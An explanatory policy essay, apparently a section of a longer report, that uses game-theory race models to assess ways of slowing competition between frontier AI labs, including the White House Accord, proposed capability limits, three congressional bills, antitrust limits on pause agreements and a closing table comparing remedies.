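In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals slow down if one firm credibly commits to being slower and safer, and everyone can end up better off. In Gan's model, when one lab almost stops its research, its rivals also slow down, but not by much. They cut research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. If one lab cuts its research only to 10%, its rivals cut theirs to 46% and the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three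 cut to 10%.

When one lab slows down, its rivals could speed up. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But the contest between them also gets closer to even, so a month's head start improves their odds by more. Gan finds that when one of *N* labs slows down slightly, the others do too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps no matter who wins. With three labs, the prize has to be more than three times as large, and with four, more than eight times.

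A lab that pauses alone can expect some benefit, but it can't count on rivals to follow. A pause would achieve more in an assurance game if rivals were waiting for somebody to go first.

A government could also provide the cautious competitor itself. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a public AI project designed for safety could encourage private firms to be more careful, according to UChicago News, which also reports that Switzerland is working on something similar. The project would have to stay cautious even when it got close to winning, or it would become one more competitor in the race.

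### Publishing the results

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead. Gan finds that labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule, devoting 0.06% of their computing power to research. Each lab's work would bring everyone's finishing date forward and add to everyone's danger in the same proportion, so a lab acting alone would weigh speed against danger just as all the labs would together. This resembles Doraszelski's result that firms hold back when a rival can copy their inventions for free.

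Real publication is slower and less complete. In the model, waiting three months before publishing would give a lab a head start that improved its odds of beating an evenly matched rival by about 25%. Labs could also keep their best ideas private. Foreign labs could read whatever American labs published, which the model leaves out. If they kept their own findings secret, they could take the lead, and American labs would again have a reason to hurry.

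If frontier AI development is a commons problem, labs do better to publish safety findings and be careful with capability findings. A method for detecting deception in models can protect people wherever a lab uses it, while a method for building stronger models can also help someone who takes no precautions. But the two kinds of findings overlap, because a technique that makes models more obedient also makes them better products.

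### The White House Accord

Five frontier labs and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each promised four layers of checks: internal controls on its models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding". The pact contains no penalties, though its text leaves room for later laws. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

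The accord doesn't limit speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in the model. Each lab still gains as much as before by hurrying. Audits could lead labs to do more safety work, but even the fivefold increase in the earlier calculation left the chance of catastrophe above 50%. The accord also does nothing to make labs pay for harm to others.

The accord could do more in an assurance game, because outside auditors can give labs the proof they need about what their rivals are doing. But the labs don't have to publish the audit results, so each may learn little about the others. If the signatories agreed on a limit and let auditors tell each of them whether the others were keeping to it, the accord could support pacing without many new institutions.

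### A limit on how capable AI may become

OpenAI's leaders have proposed something closer to a common rule. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Labs would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each step up. A week earlier, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted to base such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

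The plan resembles pacing at the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It would address both the prize and the shared risk if labs kept to it and the safeguards accounted for harm to outsiders.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan replied in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Similarly, when fisheries regulators limited the number of boats, owners bought bigger ones.

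Kaplan objects to the measure, not to limits in general, and he published Anthropic's figures, which is a small example of the disclosure labs need in an assurance game. Labs could combine perplexity with tests of what a finished model can do, though they could also dispute each added test.

Limits on capability and speed also differ in how they affect the leader. The leader stays ahead if every lab moves at the same speed, but if it has to stop at a certain level, the others catch up and the labs are level when the limit rises. In race models, competition is fiercest between level rivals, so much depends on who may pass the limit. If each lab could pass it as soon as its own safeguards were good enough, labs would have a reason to compete on safety work, but also to persuade assessors that their safeguards were ready before they were.

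### Three proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals to regulate frontier AI in the US. None had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The power to block a model, which the accord lacks, would still give labs a reason to avoid the most obvious dangers. But a lab that expected its model to pass would gain as much as before by finishing first.

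Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would help in a patent race, because labs could no longer win customers by releasing a model before the regulator considered it safe enough. But approval at release comes late if the danger starts inside the lab. A company waiting for approval could use the model to develop its successor, as Anthropic's researchers used Mythos before the public knew about it.

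The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, addresses a problem from each of the three models. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Liability would still be limited by what a lab could pay. The evaluators could make an agreement easier to trust, and limits on capability growth would stop labs from gaining a lead by hurrying, at least over other labs subject to the same limits.

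Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed takeoff also lasts 18 months, so one that began the day the bill passed would end just as those measures took effect. American rules would also not bind Chinese labs, which limits how long the government could hold American labs back without the US losing its lead.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

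American competition law could get in the way of a voluntary agreement. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they usually condemn an agreement to restrict output without considering its benefits. Felstead applies the law to four ways of pausing AI development that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023:

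| How the labs pause | Legal risk for the labs |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, with no agreement | Low |
| They sign an agreement to pause if a model fails a safety test | Considerable |
| Each agrees with the same auditor to pause if any lab's model fails | Uncertain, though the auditor's independence may help |
| A law requires them to pause | None under competition law |

The legal risk is therefore greatest for agreements between labs, the remedy that suits an assurance game best. Labs may be afraid to sign an agreement they would willingly keep. They could safely obey a government order, but they would need one less. Altman and Brockman's limits would carry this risk if labs adopted them by agreement. Anthropic's written promise to match careful rivals is probably safer because Anthropic made it alone, and American courts have not treated mere matching between competitors as an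 agreement. According to Felstead, OpenAI's promise to help a leading rival could become an illegal agreement once the rival accepted. Merging the labs would raise a separate legal problem, since the Clayton Act forbids mergers that harm competition.

Labs have more freedom to work together on safety itself. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Gan notes that courts should weigh the benefits of qualifying work on common standards. But even regular meetings under the accord may raise concerns, and private companies and states could sue a lab, as could the federal government. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law allows.

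Congress could permit agreements on the pace of research while forbidding agreements on prices. Gan points out that slower research frees computing power to serve customers, so a pause need not reduce what they can buy today. However, customers would wait longer for better models, and an exemption could also give labs an opportunity to discuss prices.

### Would the rules protect the biggest labs?

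Fudenberg and Koh note that critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. Small labs have reason to worry about how officials write the rules. In August 2026, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading companies to discuss rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller labs were unhappy.

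In the race models, protecting established labs can reduce the danger because fewer labs race and secure profits give each one more to lose. If each lab in Gan's model kept twice as much regardless of who won, and the prize stayed the same, it would need a hazard reduction of about 5.8% to wait another month, down from 8.3%. Protection increases the danger if the extra profits go only to the leader, because that makes the prize larger.

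But these models leave out many of the benefits of competition. Customers of protected labs may pay more and have less choice, and a lab that was kept out might have found a safer way to build AI. A regulator can limit these harms by applying strict rules only to the most capable AI systems, charging fees that rise with a lab's size, and publishing the standards so newcomers know what is required. Requiring newcomers at the frontier to pass the same tests as everyone else would still be reasonable, because a catastrophe caused by a start-up would be just as bad.

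### The remedies compared

The last column marks the remedies that reduce the danger whichever model is right, provided that somebody can enforce them.

| Remedy | Patent race | Commons problem | Assurance game | Helps in all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause or tax on the prize | Helps, if it narrows the gap between winner and loser | Leaves harm to outsiders unpaid | Helps, because labs need less trust | No |
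| Fewer labs | Usually helps, but not in Polborn's model | Helps a little | Helps, because each lab has fewer rivals to trust | No |
| Publishing capability findings | Helps if immediate and complete | May spread dangerous abilities | Could help or hurt | No |
| Liability or a tax on risk | Helps | Helps most directly | Helps, because racing alone pays less | **Yes**, if labs can pay |
| Required safety spending | Helps, but labs may speed up | Helps | Helps, but does not build trust in rivals' pace | **Yes**, in part |
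| Limit on all computing power | Could help or hurt | Buys time, but may cut safety work | Helps only if it binds rivals too | No |
| Verification alone | Little help, and may intensify the race | Little help | Helps, if news travels fast enough | No |
| Agreement that binds only if all sign | Helps if it has penalties | Covers harm to other labs, but not to outsiders | Helps | No |
| One lab's restraint | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps if rivals follow | No |
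| Common rule on speed or capability, with inspections | Helps | Helps if it counts harm to outsiders | Helps, though proof alone might be enough | **Yes** |
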